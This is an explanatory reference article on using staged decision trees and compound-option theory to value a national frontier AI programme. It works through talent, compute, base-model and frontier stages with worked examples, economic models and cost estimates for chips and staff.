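# Staged decision-tree models of a national frontier AI programme

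## A national AI programme as a series of choices

A national frontier AI programme is a government's effort to obtain, under its own control, an AI model about as capable as the best in the world. The programme is too large and uncertain for a single decision, so the government pays for it in stages, first for people, then for chips, then for a first model of its own, and then for an attempt to catch the leaders. After each payment it can carry on, wait, change the plan or stop. A staged decision-tree model sets out these choices in chronological order and attaches a cost, a probability or a payoff to each branch. An analyst can then calculate the programme's value before the first payment and at every later point where the government could stop.

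Dozens of governments have published strategies for "sovereign AI", meaning the ability to influence, develop and deploy AI in line with national interests, according to Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026). The idea became more urgent in June 2026, when the US Department of Commerce told Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, that it needed a licence to supply its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. Foreign customers regained access to the more widely used of the two only on 1 July. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) concludes that dependence on foreign models is a security exposure, but that only a handful of states can train frontier models at the leaders' pace.

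Dividing the programme into stages is one way to manage that tension. Before each stage, the government judges whether it is worth the cost, given what it may learn and what it would still own if it stopped after that stage. It does not have to settle at the outset whether it will reach the frontier.

### The four stages

The first stage of the programme is to build a team of researchers and engineers who can design a large training run, keep it going and repair it when it fails. A big budget does not guarantee such a team because, as Woodward and Rogoyski point out, money alone does not buy the know-how that leading laboratories have accumulated. A team is also the least secure asset a programme builds, because its members can leave.

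The next stage is compute, which means building a cluster of specialised chips, with a data centre and power supply, on which the team can train models. The team has to exist first because it must choose the hardware and make thousands of chips work on one job. In practice the two stages overlap. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a joint project of the United States, its allies and AI companies, and expects other buyers to have ordered the leading generation of chips while the project is still making its plans. Belfield therefore suggests committing in advance to buy the next generation. Power and cooling can also take years to arrange. A government can avoid losing that time by ordering before its recruits have proved themselves, but it then pays for part of the compute stage without knowing how the talent stage will turn out.

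Once a country has a team and a cluster, it can train a base model, a general model that developers build from scratch on a large body of data and then adapt to particular uses. Most countries instead take an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, and adjust it to local languages and needs. A country that trains its own base model gets a model it can use and change without a foreign supplier, as well as the first hard evidence of whether its team can do the work. *Sovereign AI* (2025) treats national control of AI as a planner's problem, and its equations include the dependence on earlier stages. Control over models rises with spending on models, but also with data and computing infrastructure, and if either lags, more model spending achieves little in practice.

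The frontier attempt is a further and usually much larger effort to produce a frontier model, one about as capable as the best in the world at the time. It needs more chips than the base model did and a team that has already been through a full training run. Because the best models keep improving, a country that reaches the frontier soon has to decide whether to try again. Belfield expects the decision to fund another generation of cluster and model to recur every one to two years.

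Other writers divide the subject by inputs. Leicht's *Import Imperatives* lists capital, energy, chips, talent and, less directly, the ability to turn software innovation into revenue. These inputs fit the four stages fairly easily. Energy and chips belong to compute, every stage needs capital, and revenue matters most after a frontier attempt, when someone has to pay for the next one.

### How a decision tree works

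A decision tree has two kinds of fork. At a decision point, the government chooses whether to continue, wait, change the plan or stop. At a chance event, the outcome is uncertain, such as whether recruitment works or the base model performs well, and each branch carries a probability. Costs appear on the branches where the government pays them, and payoffs appear at the ends. The probabilities are conditional success odds, meaning the chance that a stage succeeds given that all the earlier ones have. A 40% chance on the frontier branch therefore applies to a country that already has a good team, a cluster and a working base model, not to one that has only announced a strategy.

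Some branches of the tree end before the programme is complete. If the government stops after the compute stage, it still has chips and staff, and if it stops after the base model, it has a usable model below the frontier. What it keeps is the stage's fallback value. Never starting also has a value, because the country can still rent foreign models or run open-weight ones on its own machines. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of domestic infrastructure for sensitive government work at tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. An analyst should measure every payoff in the tree against the value of never starting, because almost any programme looks good compared with having no AI at all.

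Analysts solve a decision tree by backward induction. They start at the last decision, choose the better option and record its value at that fork, then repeat this one step earlier each time until they reach the first payment.

A small example shows why the method matters. A government can pay 5 (in billions of dollars, say) for a trial stage that has a 50% chance of success. If the trial succeeds, the government may then pay 100 for a main attempt, which has a 40% chance of yielding 300. Suppose first that the government commits at the start to making both payments, whatever the trial's result. Its chance of reaching the 300 is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%, so the expected payoff is 60. The cost is 105, so the programme has an expected value of −45.

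Now suppose the government can stop after the trial. Backward induction starts with the main attempt. Once the trial has succeeded, the main attempt is worth 0.4 × 300 − 100 = 20, which is better than stopping, so the government would go ahead. The trial has a 50% chance of success and costs 5, so the programme is worth 0.5 × 20 − 5 = +5.

| What happens | Probability | Result if committed to both payments | Result if free to stop |
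|---|---|---|---|
| Trial fails | 50% | −105 | −5 |
| Trial succeeds, main attempt fails | 30% | −105 | −105 |
| Trial and main attempt succeed | 20% | +195 | +195 |
| Probability-weighted average | | −45 | +5 |

The costs, odds and prize are identical in both columns. The difference of 50 comes entirely from the half of cases in which the trial fails and the government keeps its 100. Even the better version loses money four times out of five, and its value is sensitive to the odds. If the main attempt has a 35% chance of success instead of 40%, the programme is worth −2.5 and the government should not begin. Fallback value raises the programme's worth. If a failed trial still leaves trained staff worth 4, the programme is worth 7 at the original 40% odds.

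Public bodies already use this comparison for other kinds of investment. The *Technical Policy Briefing Notes* from PIK, a German climate research institute, contrast a tree in which each decision takes its value from the outcomes that follow it with an ordinary cost-benefit figure, which is a weighted average over every branch. For companies, Kurz, Stricker and colleagues (2026) argue in *Firm Valuation When AI Shapes the Business Model* that the standard method of discounting forecast cash flows in effect assigns no value to the right to defer, expand or abandon. They also object that when one growth rate stands in for every milestone, two analysts who disagree about the total cannot find the source of their disagreement. This objection applies at least as well to ministries.

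### Why the programme is a compound option

An option is the right, but not the obligation, to do something at a known price. In the example, spending 5 buys a chance at the option to pay 100. A compound option is an option whose exercise yields another option, and a national programme has this form throughout. A government that pays for talent and succeeds can then choose to pay for compute. Once it has compute, it can choose to build a base model, and if that model is good, it can choose to make a frontier attempt. The arithmetic for a longer chain repeats the two-stage calculation.

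Staging adds value only if the government learns something before the next bill arrives and can act on what it learns. The New Zealand Ministry of Transport's *Adaptive Investment Management* argues that a staged or modular design lets the owner of a road or railway project expand or contract it as information comes in, while a commitment that nobody can alter leaves the owner worse off if the project loses value. Belfield's model is CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, whose members decided on each new accelerator separately as the machines grew larger and more expensive. Advance orders for chips make it harder to change course, as does a minister's promise of a frontier model by a certain year. A programme with such commitments has four stages on paper, but its value may lie closer to the −45 than to the +5.

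Waiting is also an option. Designing Buildings Wiki's *Real option theory* quotes a passage from the British Treasury's 2020 appraisal guidance that links real options analysis to the benefit of delaying a decision while knowledge is increasing. Whether delay helps an AI programme depends on what the programme is for.

### What counts as success

Nobody can give the odds of success for a national programme without saying what success is, and there are at least three reasonable definitions.

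A government may want a model of fixed ability, good enough for a list of tasks it can write down today. Much defensive security work consists of such tasks, including sorting through logs and reviewing code. Delay makes this target easier to reach, because the training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) needed for a given level of performance keeps falling. Woodward and Rogoyski write that a determined state can always build last year's model. They cite a 2024 estimate that better algorithms alone halve the compute needed about every eight months, which would reduce it to an eighth in two years.

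Training compute is a poor definition of success in itself, although it is tempting because it is easy to count. According to Belfield's figures, OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 with about 2 × 10²¹ operations and GPT-4 in 2022 with about 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times as many. If a country made the GPT-4 figure its goal, by the time it got there that amount of compute would no longer correspond to the same ability, and the leaders would have moved on.

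The second definition is a fixed lag, such as a follower model that stays no more than twelve months behind the leaders. The target moves at the leaders' speed, so the country has to keep spending to hold its position. A lag is also hard to measure because it depends on the test used, so any commitment to a twelve-month lag needs to specify the test. In July 2026 the British and American government testing institutes assessed Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it took full control of the target program in none of 41 software-exploitation tasks, while the most capable closed models averaged twenty. It completed an attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. The first result suggests that the model lacks an ability altogether, and the second that it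 has the ability but is unreliable.

Parity, the third, means matching the best models in the world. Chatham House holds that no middle power (roughly, a country with AI ambitions that is neither the United States nor China) can feasibly compete with American and Chinese scale and spending. Leicht thinks middle powers are exceedingly unlikely to build their own frontier systems. Both judgements concern countries acting alone, and neither provides the numbers a decision tree needs. In a separate essay, *The Moonshot*, Leicht considers a coalition of democracies in which Europe would contribute its economic and industrial base, and Canada and Britain would contribute technical talent, but notes that Europe has neither a frontier laboratory nor the compute to train a frontier model.

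A model at parity with the frontier is also less than twelve months behind it, so at any given date parity can't be more likely than a lag of less than twelve months. People who agree on every fact may still disagree about whether a programme is hopeless or achievable because they have different targets in mind.

The definition changes the payoff too. *Against Comparative Advantage* argues for national models as an always-on fallback for some uses, with access to American frontier models still the priority. On that view, a programme can succeed without ever attempting to build a frontier model. According to Tech Policy Press' *What Sovereign AI Budgets Actually Buy*, Switzerland's open model Apertus gives the country less raw capability but more independence than spending a similar sum on commercial access would. A budget office should have to state which of those it is paying for.

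### Renunciation, and what a tree needs

Renunciation is a binding promise not to carry out one or more of the stages. It removes a branch from the tree, whereas a government that only stops after its base model can still decide to make the frontier attempt later. The value a country gives up by renouncing is the value of the tree with the branch minus its value without it, both measured at the date of the promise. Anything the country receives in exchange is counted separately.

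In the two-stage example, if the government promises before the trial never to make the main attempt, the trial has no purpose and the programme's value falls from +5 to 0. An identically worded promise lowers the value by 20 if the government makes it the day after a successful trial, and does not change the value if the government makes it the day after a failed one.

Nobody appears to have published a complete decision tree for a national frontier programme. Kurz and colleagues come closest in method, but they estimate the value of firms, and they describe their one worked case as a demonstration, not an empirical validation. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) models nations with a diagram of causes and limits, in which national power depends on a country's total computing capability, but it has no sequence of priced choices. Belfield sets out a sequence that starts with a pilot project and moves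 to larger clusters if the pilot succeeds, but assigns no probabilities to the branches.

Such a tree can be filled in only as far as its costs, odds and decision points can be estimated. Costs look the easiest to estimate because chips, salaries and electricity have prices, although a price from two years ago may be of little use. Odds are harder. Kurz and colleagues observe that applied work usually takes stage probabilities from market volatility or from unstructured expert opinion, and a national AI programme has no traded shares whose volatility could be measured. That leaves expert judgement and reference classes, which are sets of comparable past attempts from which an analyst takes a success rate. A government can write decision points into its plan, as South Korea has done, but a date in a plan counts as a decision point only if the government could really stop on that date. The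 evidence for that is in contracts, budget rules and past behaviour.

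## Theory: valuing stages that can be abandoned

A single formula extends the two-stage example to any number of stages. It is a recursion, which means that it defines the value of the programme at one stage in terms of its value at the next:

V(i) = max[F(i), −C(i) + p(i) × d × V(i+1) + (1 − p(i)) × F(i)]

The symbols have these meanings:

- i is the number of the stage, from 1 for talent to 4 for the frontier attempt.
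- V(i) is the value of the programme at the decision point just before stage i.
- F(i) is the fallback value at that point.
- C(i) is the cost of the stage.
- p(i) is the stage's conditional probability of success.
- d is the discount factor, which reduces the value of anything that arrives later. For a stage that lasts two years and a discount rate of 4% a year, d is 1/1.04², or about 0.92.

"Max" is the larger of the two amounts in the brackets, which are the values of stopping and continuing. A government keeps F(i) if it stops and pays C(i) if it continues. If the stage then succeeds, the government reaches the next decision point, which is worth V(i+1) but comes later. If the stage fails, the government still has F(i). Backward induction starts from V(5), the value of having a frontier model, and ends at V(1).

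Rearranging the comparison shows that continuing is better than stopping when p(i) is greater than the break-even probability, C(i) / [d × V(i+1) − F(i)], which is the cost of the stage divided by what success would add. In the earlier example, with no discounting or fallback value, the main attempt costs 100 and success yields 300, so the break-even probability is one third. For the trial it is 5/20, or 25%. Officials who disagree about whether a stage has a 50% or a 70% chance of success can still agree to approve it if both figures are above break-even.

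Delay also affects whether the programme is worth starting. If each stage takes long enough that d is 0.9, the main attempt is worth 0.4 × 0.9 × 300 − 100 = 8, instead of 20. The trial is then worth 0.5 × 0.9 × 8 = 3.6, which is less than its cost of 5, so the government should not start.

A base model that is valuable as a fallback strengthens the case for the first three stages but weakens the case for the fourth, the frontier attempt, unless it also improves that attempt's odds of success. Suppose, again without discounting, that a successful trial gives the country a model worth 60, which it keeps if the frontier attempt fails. Making the attempt is then worth 0.4 × 300 + 0.6 × 60 − 100 = 56. That is less than 60, so the government should stop after the trial. The programme as a whole is worth 0.5 × 60 − 5 = 25, up from 5 without the fallback.

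In the formula, the programme ends at the first failure, but a real laboratory would often try again. If every main attempt has the same 40% chance of success, the government needs 2.5 attempts on average, and the right to keep trying is worth 300 − 250 = 50. With constant odds, the government should also keep trying however often it fails. If it treats failure as evidence, it has to lower its estimate of the chance of success after each failed attempt and stop once that estimate drops below one third.

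### What the option papers add

In 1979 the economist Robert Geske extended the Black-Scholes model, the standard formula for pricing an option on a share, to compound options, which are options on other options. The formula can also price risky debt, according to *The valuation of compound options*, a later paper with the same title as Geske's. Like Black-Scholes, Geske's formula starts from the share's current price and how much that price fluctuates. All the uncertainty in it therefore comes from movements in a market price, and no stage can fail for technical reasons. No market prices a national team's risk of failure, so the odds in a national tree are judgements rather than figures derived from market prices.

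Roberts and Weitzman (1981), in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, analyse something closer to a research programme. The sponsor pays stage by stage, receives the benefit only after the last stage, and can stop at any time. Each stage also reveals part of the final benefit. At any point the sponsor therefore has an estimate of the benefit with an average, μ, and a standard deviation, σ, which measures how far the truth may lie from the average. If C is the expected cost of finishing, the sponsor should continue as long as

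C ≤ E[Y | Y ≥ μ]

where Y is a normally distributed variable with average zero and standard deviation σ. The right-hand side is the average of all values of Y that are at least μ.

Under this rule, if finishing costs 100 and there is no uncertainty, the sponsor should continue only if the benefit is at least 100. If σ is 50, the expected benefit need only be above about 79, and if σ is 100, the threshold falls to about 30. Once σ exceeds roughly 1.25 times the remaining cost, the threshold is below zero, so the sponsor should continue even if the average completed project would do harm, because it will stop before completing a bad one. Roberts and Weitzman compare this to a seismic test before drilling for oil. The test does not change the amount of oil, but it is cheap and may prevent an expensive mistake.

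Those thresholds are too generous for a national AI programme. They are based on the assumption that the sponsor can stop at any moment, as if the stages were infinitely small, while a government may have to commit most of the price of a cluster before it learns anything from it. Roberts and Weitzman also assume that σ falls in proportion to the remaining cost, a compromise between one economist's view that uncertainty falls faster and another's that it often falls more slowly. The slower case is the worrying one for AI, because if a good base model reveals little about whether the team can reach the frontier, the first three stages are an expensive way to learn little.

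*Time to Build, Option Value, and Investment Decisions* (Majd and Pindyck, working paper 1985; journal article 1987) considers a firm building a factory that earns nothing until it is complete. The firm cannot spend faster than a fixed rate, and each outlay buys an option to make the next one. The value of a finished factory rises and falls with the market, whether or not the firm is building. In the main example, the factory costs 6 million, the firm can spend at most 1 million a year, and the finished factory's value fluctuates by about 20% a year. With 5 million still to spend, the firm should continue only if a finished factory would be worth at least 9.49 million today. Below that, it should pause and see whether the value recovers. A firm that checks only whether value exceeds cost will invest far too much.

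Greater uncertainty thus favours starting in Roberts and Weitzman's model and holding back in Majd and Pindyck's. The results are compatible because the sponsor in the first model has to spend money to learn, while in the second, information arrives whether or not the firm invests. Majd and Pindyck also assume that the firm can halt and resume at no cost. An AI programme can't do that, because its engineers would find other jobs during the pause and its chips would lose value.

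### Learning by spending and learning by waiting

Pindyck's *Investments of Uncertain Cost* (1992; journal version 1993) combines both sources of information in one model. Technical uncertainty concerns how much time, effort and material a project will need, and a firm can resolve it only by carrying out the project. Input-cost uncertainty concerns the prices of labour and materials, and regulatory changes that alter how much of them the project requires. Prices and regulations change whether or not the firm invests, so it can learn about them by waiting.

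Pindyck gives a small example of each. In the first, a firm pays $1 to begin a project that is worth $2.80 when completed. There is a 50% chance that the $1 completes it; otherwise, the firm must spend another $4. The expected cost of completing the project is $3, so it appears to lose 20 cents. But the firm can abandon the project if it needs the extra $4, which makes the project worth 0.5 × 2.80 − 1 = $0.40, so the firm should begin.

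In the second example, a project costs $3 today and yields $3.20. Next year the cost will be either $2 or $4, with equal probability. Investing now earns $0.20. If the firm waits, it will invest only if the cost falls to $2, so waiting is worth 0.5 × $1.20 = $0.60. The firm should therefore wait a year, even though investing now would be profitable.

Pindyck then applies the model to American nuclear power plants at the end of 1982. A kilowatt of capacity was worth about $2,000 when complete and was expected to cost $1,435 on average. With no uncertainty, a utility should have built whenever the expected cost was below $1,550. This ceiling was lower than $2,000 because construction took roughly ten years. Technical uncertainty alone raised the ceiling to between $1,609 and $1,881. When Pindyck added cost fluctuations of 7% a year, it fell to between $1,260 and $1,293, and the average plant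 was no longer worth starting. With fluctuations of 20% a year, it fell below $900, low enough to justify halting plants that were 40% complete.

Most of those fluctuations came from unpredictable regulation, not from the prices of labour and materials. Changing export controls on chips could have a similar effect on a national AI programme. However, Pindyck expects research and development to be an exception, because its technical uncertainty is so large that it can outweigh uncertainty about input costs.

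All four stages of an AI programme contain some of each, in different proportions:

| Stage | What only spending reveals | What waiting reveals | Main kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talent | Whether the team can run and repair a large training job | Salaries, and how many experienced people become available | Technical |
| Compute | Whether the staff can make thousands of chips work together | Chip prices, export rules and the cost of power | Input cost |
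| Base model | Whether the team's data and methods produce a good model | Better published methods and cheaper chips | Technical |
| Frontier attempt | How close the team can come to the leaders | Where the leaders have got to, and what it costs to match them | Both |

The division suggests that a government should test its team early and buy hardware later. It can do both by renting chips for the team's first training runs. Long queues for chips or grid connections weaken the case for delaying the purchase.

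Pindyck also explains that when no traded asset moves in step with a project's risks, no theory supplies the correct discount rate, and the analyst has to choose one by making an assumption about the decision-maker's attitude to risk. In a national tree, the discount factor d is therefore partly a judgement too.

### Which task to do first

The models of Roberts and Weitzman and of Pindyck fix the order of the work. A government can sometimes choose the order, and if the tasks are independent and must all succeed, a simple rule gives the cheapest one.

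Take two tasks, A and B. The government stops at the first failure, so it pays for the second task only if the first succeeds. If it begins with A, its expected cost is C(A) + p(A) × C(B). If it begins with B, its expected cost is C(B) + p(B) × C(A). The chance that both succeed is p(A) × p(B) in either order, so the expected prize is the same and only the cost matters. A should come first when

C(A) + p(A) × C(B) < C(B) + p(B) × C(A)

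Collecting the terms gives C(A) × (1 − p(B)) < C(B) × (1 − p(A)), which is the same as

C(A) / (1 − p(A)) < C(B) / (1 − p(B))

So the government should begin with the task that has the lowest ratio of cost to probability of failure. The rule holds for any number of tasks. Swapping two adjacent tasks does not affect the cost of the others, and any list that is not in order of this ratio has two adjacent tasks that can be swapped to lower the total cost.

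Starting with the more expensive task can lower the expected total cost. Suppose task A costs 10 and has a 90% chance of success, while task B costs 30 and has a 40% chance. The ratios of cost to probability of failure are 100 for A and 50 for B. Starting with B costs 30 + 0.4 × 10 = 34 on average, while starting with A costs 10 + 0.9 × 30 = 37. B is much more likely to show that the programme cannot work, which would save the cost of A.

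The four main stages mostly have to run in order, because each needs what the earlier ones produce. A government has more freedom with the tasks within and around those stages. It can apply for export licences, secure a site, negotiate for data and test a small team on rented chips in almost any order.

When one task must precede another, the government should also rate the pair as a unit. For example, suppose recruiting a core team costs 20 and has a 90% chance of success, a test by that team costs 10 and has a 50% chance, and preparing a site costs 30 and has a 60% chance. Recruitment alone has a ratio of cost to chance of failure of 200, worse than the site's 75. But recruitment followed by the test costs 29 on average and has a 55% chance of failure, a ratio of about 53. The government should therefore recruit, test and only then prepare the site, at an expected cost of 42.5. Starting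 with the site would raise the expected cost to 47.4.

The rule assumes that a failed programme leaves nothing of value and that delay does no harm. Both assumptions are doubtful here. A prepared site has other uses, so buying one is less risky than its ratio suggests. A programme chasing the leaders may also prefer to do everything at once. In the two-task example, doing A and B simultaneously costs 40 instead of 34 but finishes sooner. The odds of success may not be independent either, since a weak team lowers them for every later task, which is another reason to test the team early.

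### Why the advice to wait splits in two

The standard lesson of the option literature is that uncertainty makes it worth waiting before an irreversible investment. Whether this applies to AI depends on the target, because delay makes some targets cheaper and others more expensive.

The price of a model of fixed ability falls as chips and methods improve. Pindyck's second example can be adapted to show how this affects the value of waiting. If next year's cost is $1 or $3, instead of $2 or $4, waiting is worth 0.5 × 2.20 + 0.5 × 0.20 = $1.20, six times as much as investing now.

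Parity may become more expensive, because the leaders keep spending and improving while the country waits. If next year's cost is $3 or $5, waiting is worth only 0.5 × $0.20 = $0.10, and the firm should invest immediately. But the cost of catching up could also fall if the leaders slow down or their methods spread quickly.

While a government waits for a cheaper model, the country goes without the model's benefits. Ignoring interest, a year's delay is worthwhile if the price falls by more than the value of a year's use. If the price halves every year, the government should wait until a year's use is worth at least half the current price. A model urgently needed for defence would meet this condition more easily than one that is only a convenience.

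A rising price of parity makes a later attempt worse than one today, but it does not always justify acting quickly, because today's attempt may already have a negative value. In that case the government should drop the frontier attempt altogether. Arguments that a country must act "now or never" often leave out the possibility that "never" is the better choice.

To include these effects, the analyst adds a third amount inside the brackets of the recursion, the value of waiting a year. It equals the discounted value of the same decision a year later, with that year's cost, odds and payoff, minus what the government pays to maintain the team and equipment.

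### Two models of firms

In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, Tewari (2026) models a firm that can deploy AI now, run a pilot or wait. The model has two dates, and the best available AI improves by an uncertain amount between them. The firm's gross profit depends on its own skill multiplied by the capability of the AI it uses. Deploying at the first date earns money immediately, but the installed system captures only part of the later improvement. A pilot costs less and raises the firm's skill, but earns nothing. After piloting or waiting, the firm sees how much AI has improved and deploys only if doing so is profitable.

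A pilot is better than waiting exactly when the value it adds to the later decision, discounted to the present, exceeds its cost. Greater uncertainty about the future of AI raises the value of both piloting and waiting but leaves the value of immediate deployment unchanged, because a firm that has already deployed can't avoid the bad outcomes. Faster expected progress can also make immediate deployment relatively less attractive, which Tewari calls the "AI waiting paradox". In one case, Tewari assumes that AI will on average be 1.8 times as capable at the second date and that an installed system captures 20% of the improvement. The pilot is then worth 0.117 in the model's units, waiting 0.014 and deployment −0.098. If the system captures 80%, deployment is worth 0.358 and becomes the best choice. Tewari chose these inputs for illustration rather than estimating them from data.

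In a national programme, the rough equivalent of the pilot is recruiting a small team and training models on rented chips. The share of later progress that an installed system captures resembles the share of a cluster and its software that remains useful for the next generation of models. But Tewari's pilot always succeeds, so the model has no probabilities of success at each stage, and it includes competitors only as a fixed cost of delay. More importantly, the firm benefits from progress at outside laboratories because it can buy the result, while the same progress moves the target further away for a country trying to match those laboratories. The advice to pilot early and commit late therefore suits a government that wants a fixed capability much better than one that wants parity.

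Kurz and colleagues multiply the value of reaching each milestone by the probability of reaching it, discount the result, add up the discounted values and subtract the initial investment. They apply this method to a Swiss start-up developing energy-trading software. The company has to pass four gates in two years, and its investors will release CHF 13.5 million of the promised CHF 15 million only if two trial customers become paying customers by the second gate. The estimated probabilities of reaching the gates are 82%, 67%, 52% and 38%.

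These are probabilities as seen from the start, not conditional on having passed the previous gate. Dividing each by the one before gives conditional probabilities of 82%, 82%, 78% and 73%. The two sets are easy to confuse, and an analyst who entered the original four figures in the recursion would put the chance of passing every gate at 11%, when Kurz and colleagues put it at 38%.

The company's estimated value is CHF 100 million. Raising or lowering all four probabilities by ten percentage points gives a range of CHF 77 million to CHF 123 million, and the last gate accounts for about half of the change. The CHF 100 million estimate equals the valuation the company was seeking. Kurz and colleagues take this as a sign of consistency, but it is weak evidence because the inputs come from the company's own plan.

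A more basic drawback for a national tree is that the formula contains no "max", so it does not compare continuing with stopping at each gate. A careless analyst could also count the same future twice, because a milestone's value includes the value of later decisions and the formula adds the later milestones separately. The recursion avoids this because V(i+1) enters only once.

To estimate the probabilities, experts compare the options on five criteria, such as technical feasibility and access to data, and Kurz and colleagues convert the resulting scores using base rates that they describe as illustrative. They acknowledge that observed success rates for such milestones do not yet exist on any scale, unlike in pharmaceuticals, where companies have decades of data on how often drugs pass each phase of testing.

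### Two models of nations

The planner in *Sovereign AI* divides a fixed budget among data, compute, models and "norms" (fitting AI to local languages and values). Because each extra unit of spending achieves less than the one before, the planner should divide the budget so that the last unit spent in each area adds the same amount of sovereignty. The planner should also increase openness to foreign technology until the benefit of a little more openness equals the added risk of dependence.

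For India, the model includes a hurdle based on the cost of raising public money. An older estimate puts the full cost of one rupee of Indian public spending at 1.54 to 2.17 rupees. With a weight of 0.7 on sovereignty, a project has to return roughly 2.2 to 3.1 units of benefit per rupee. *Sovereign AI* concludes that India should favour adapted models for areas such as health and agriculture over pursuing a single frontier model. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates face a lower hurdle because they have more money to spend and value sovereignty more highly. A staged tree needs the same adjustment because taxes fund every C(i).

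The planner's problem is too smooth to describe stages, though. In it, half the spending on compute buys somewhat more than half the benefit, whereas half a training run may produce nothing useful. Its equation for models also adds the contribution of data and compute to that of direct spending, so a country could in principle gain full control over models without any compute. The problem has only one period, so the planner cannot learn, stop or wait. It also assumes that spending has a guaranteed result and that no rival moves the frontier.

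*GATE* (Epoch AI, 2025) is a planning model that can include learning. It simulates investment in AI for the world economy, and in an optional version investors are unsure how much computing power it takes to automate work and revise their beliefs as results come in. However, its planner acts for the whole world, so no country decides whether to enter or drop out.

*AI Sovereignty* does include a rival nation. Its diagram is a system-dynamics model, in which causes and effects feed back on one another after delays. A shortage of chips, water, electricity or skilled workers prompts investment, which relieves the shortage only later. If one input arrives much later than the others, it limits growth however plentiful the rest are. Each nation tries to expand its own inputs and may try to damage its adversary's. The risk is real, since Iran attacked two Amazon data centres in the United Arab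 Emirates on 1 March 2026.

The model counts how many frontier models a nation has in the newest generation and in the last three, so a country that stops producing new ones falls behind. It also reveals a weakness in the simple recursion, which treats the fallback value of a cluster as fixed even though an enemy can destroy the cluster or a supplier can withhold spare parts. To use this in a tree, an analyst would need the probability of such losses and the cost and success rate of each stage. The diagram contains none of these numbers, and its developers leave the simulation that would require them to future work.

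## What people, chips and sites cost

To use the recursion, a government needs a cost for each stage. For talent and compute, it can start from the market prices of inputs such as engineers' time, chips, buildings and electricity. In June 2026, days after the United States cut off foreign access to Anthropic's best models, Leicht published an itemised budget for a four-year attempt by a coalition of democracies to reach the frontier.

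### A budget of about $500 billion

| Line | Billions of dollars | What the figure rests on |
|---|---|---|
| 3 million chips in data centres | 275–300 | Market prices for chips and buildings; a guess at the number of chips |
| Political support | 80 | A guess |
| Staff | 65 | Press reports of pay offers; guesses at the number of people |
| Rented compute | 25 | The known price of one large contract |
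| Buying existing AI companies | 25 | Recent valuations; a guess at how many to buy |
| Energy and grid | 13 | Electricity prices; a guess at the grid works |
| Foreign AI agents | 3 | A guess at what suppliers would charge a future rival |
| Total | 486–511 | |

Chips and data centres, rented compute, companies and energy make up about 70% of the total. These have market prices, but Leicht still had to choose the quantities. Adding or removing a million chips would change the total by $92–100 billion, more than the whole staff bill. Leicht warns that the chip and data-centre figures may be "off by a lot" and claims only to have the right order of magnitude.

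Leicht arrives at 3 million chips by assuming that the project needs about as much compute as one major American laboratory had scheduled, because it would serve fewer customers but might do more research. That benchmark has probably risen since June. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. That sum is not directly comparable with the project's cost, since Anthropic also needs chips to serve its customers and some of its leases run for decades, but the gap suggests that 3 million chips may be too few.

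The $80 billion for political support has no market price. It would fund cheaper electricity for industry, payments to regions that host data centres, and dividends for people the project harms. Leicht calls it "effectively a package of bribes". For a treasury, all of this is spending. For the country as a whole, much of it only moves money from taxpayers to other residents, so an analyst who counts the full $80 billion as a cost should also count what the recipients gain.

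Leicht organised the budget by purchase, so an analyst has to sort it into stages. A coalition that wanted to test its team for a year before building anything would buy the companies ($25 billion), compensate recruits for the shares they give up ($10 billion), pay a quarter of the four-year wage bill ($13 billion), rent a large cluster ($15 billion) and buy access to foreign AI agents ($2 billion). The test would cost about $65 billion, an eighth of the total, and the coalition could then decide whether to spend the $275–300 billion on its own data centres.

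Leicht opposes staging of this kind. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity, Leicht argued that members should pay in on the first day with no right to take the money back, because Washington would try to lure them away one at a time. The coalition would give up its option to stop in exchange for better odds of staying together. In the two-stage example from the start of this reference, commitment lowered the programme's value from +5 to −45. To get back to +5, the committed version would need a 37% chance of winning the prize, up from 20%, which is a large increase for a clause against defection to produce.

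Renting preserves more freedom. Leicht notes that Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month to rent a cluster from xAI, another American developer, so $25 billion would cover 20 months of a similar contract. Cape Fear Advisors reports in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, citing the supplier's share prospectus, that the contract runs to May 2029 but either side can cancel it at 90 days' notice. A government renting on those terms would never be committed to more than about $3.75 billion of rent, but it could also lose the cluster at 90 days' notice.

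### What the price of a chip includes

Leicht's chip line works out at $92,000–100,000 per "Blackwell class" chip. Blackwell is a generation of graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia. Developers train most AI models on GPUs. The price also includes a share of the server, the network and a "somewhat secure" data centre, plus a premium because the project would be inexperienced and entering a crowded market.

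According to Money Today's *Next-generation chip 'Rubin' grows increasingly expensive* (2026), South Korea's science ministry plans to spend 3.85 trillion won of the 2027 budget on 140 racks of Rubin GPUs, the generation after Blackwell. Each rack is a cabinet of connected servers that costs 27.5 billion won and holds 72 GPUs, 36 ordinary processors, switches, network cards and liquid cooling. The purchase comes to 10,080 GPUs at about 382 million won each, including the other equipment. That is about $283,000 per GPU at 1,350 won to the dollar, the rate implied by the newspaper's conversions, and roughly three times Leicht's figure.

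Part of the difference is a margin in the ministry's budget. The investment bank Bernstein estimated in June that a Rubin rack would cost $9.1 million, or $126,000 per GPU, and Morgan Stanley put it at about $7.8 million. The ministry budgeted more than $20 million. It said the figure allows for infrastructure and further price rises, according to Money Today's *Next-generation chip 'Rubin' keeps getting more expensive* (2026). The ministry may pay less than it budgeted.

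The chips also differ. 최 (2026), in *정부, GPU 확보전 내년 '베라 루빈' 1만장 올인*, a report in the South Korean newspaper Electronic Times, describes Rubin as up to six times as fast as Blackwell in training. If one Rubin were even three times as fast as one Blackwell, the South Korean price per unit of computing would be about the same as Leicht's. An analyst should therefore price computing rather than chips, because 3 million chips can provide very different amounts of it depending on the model.

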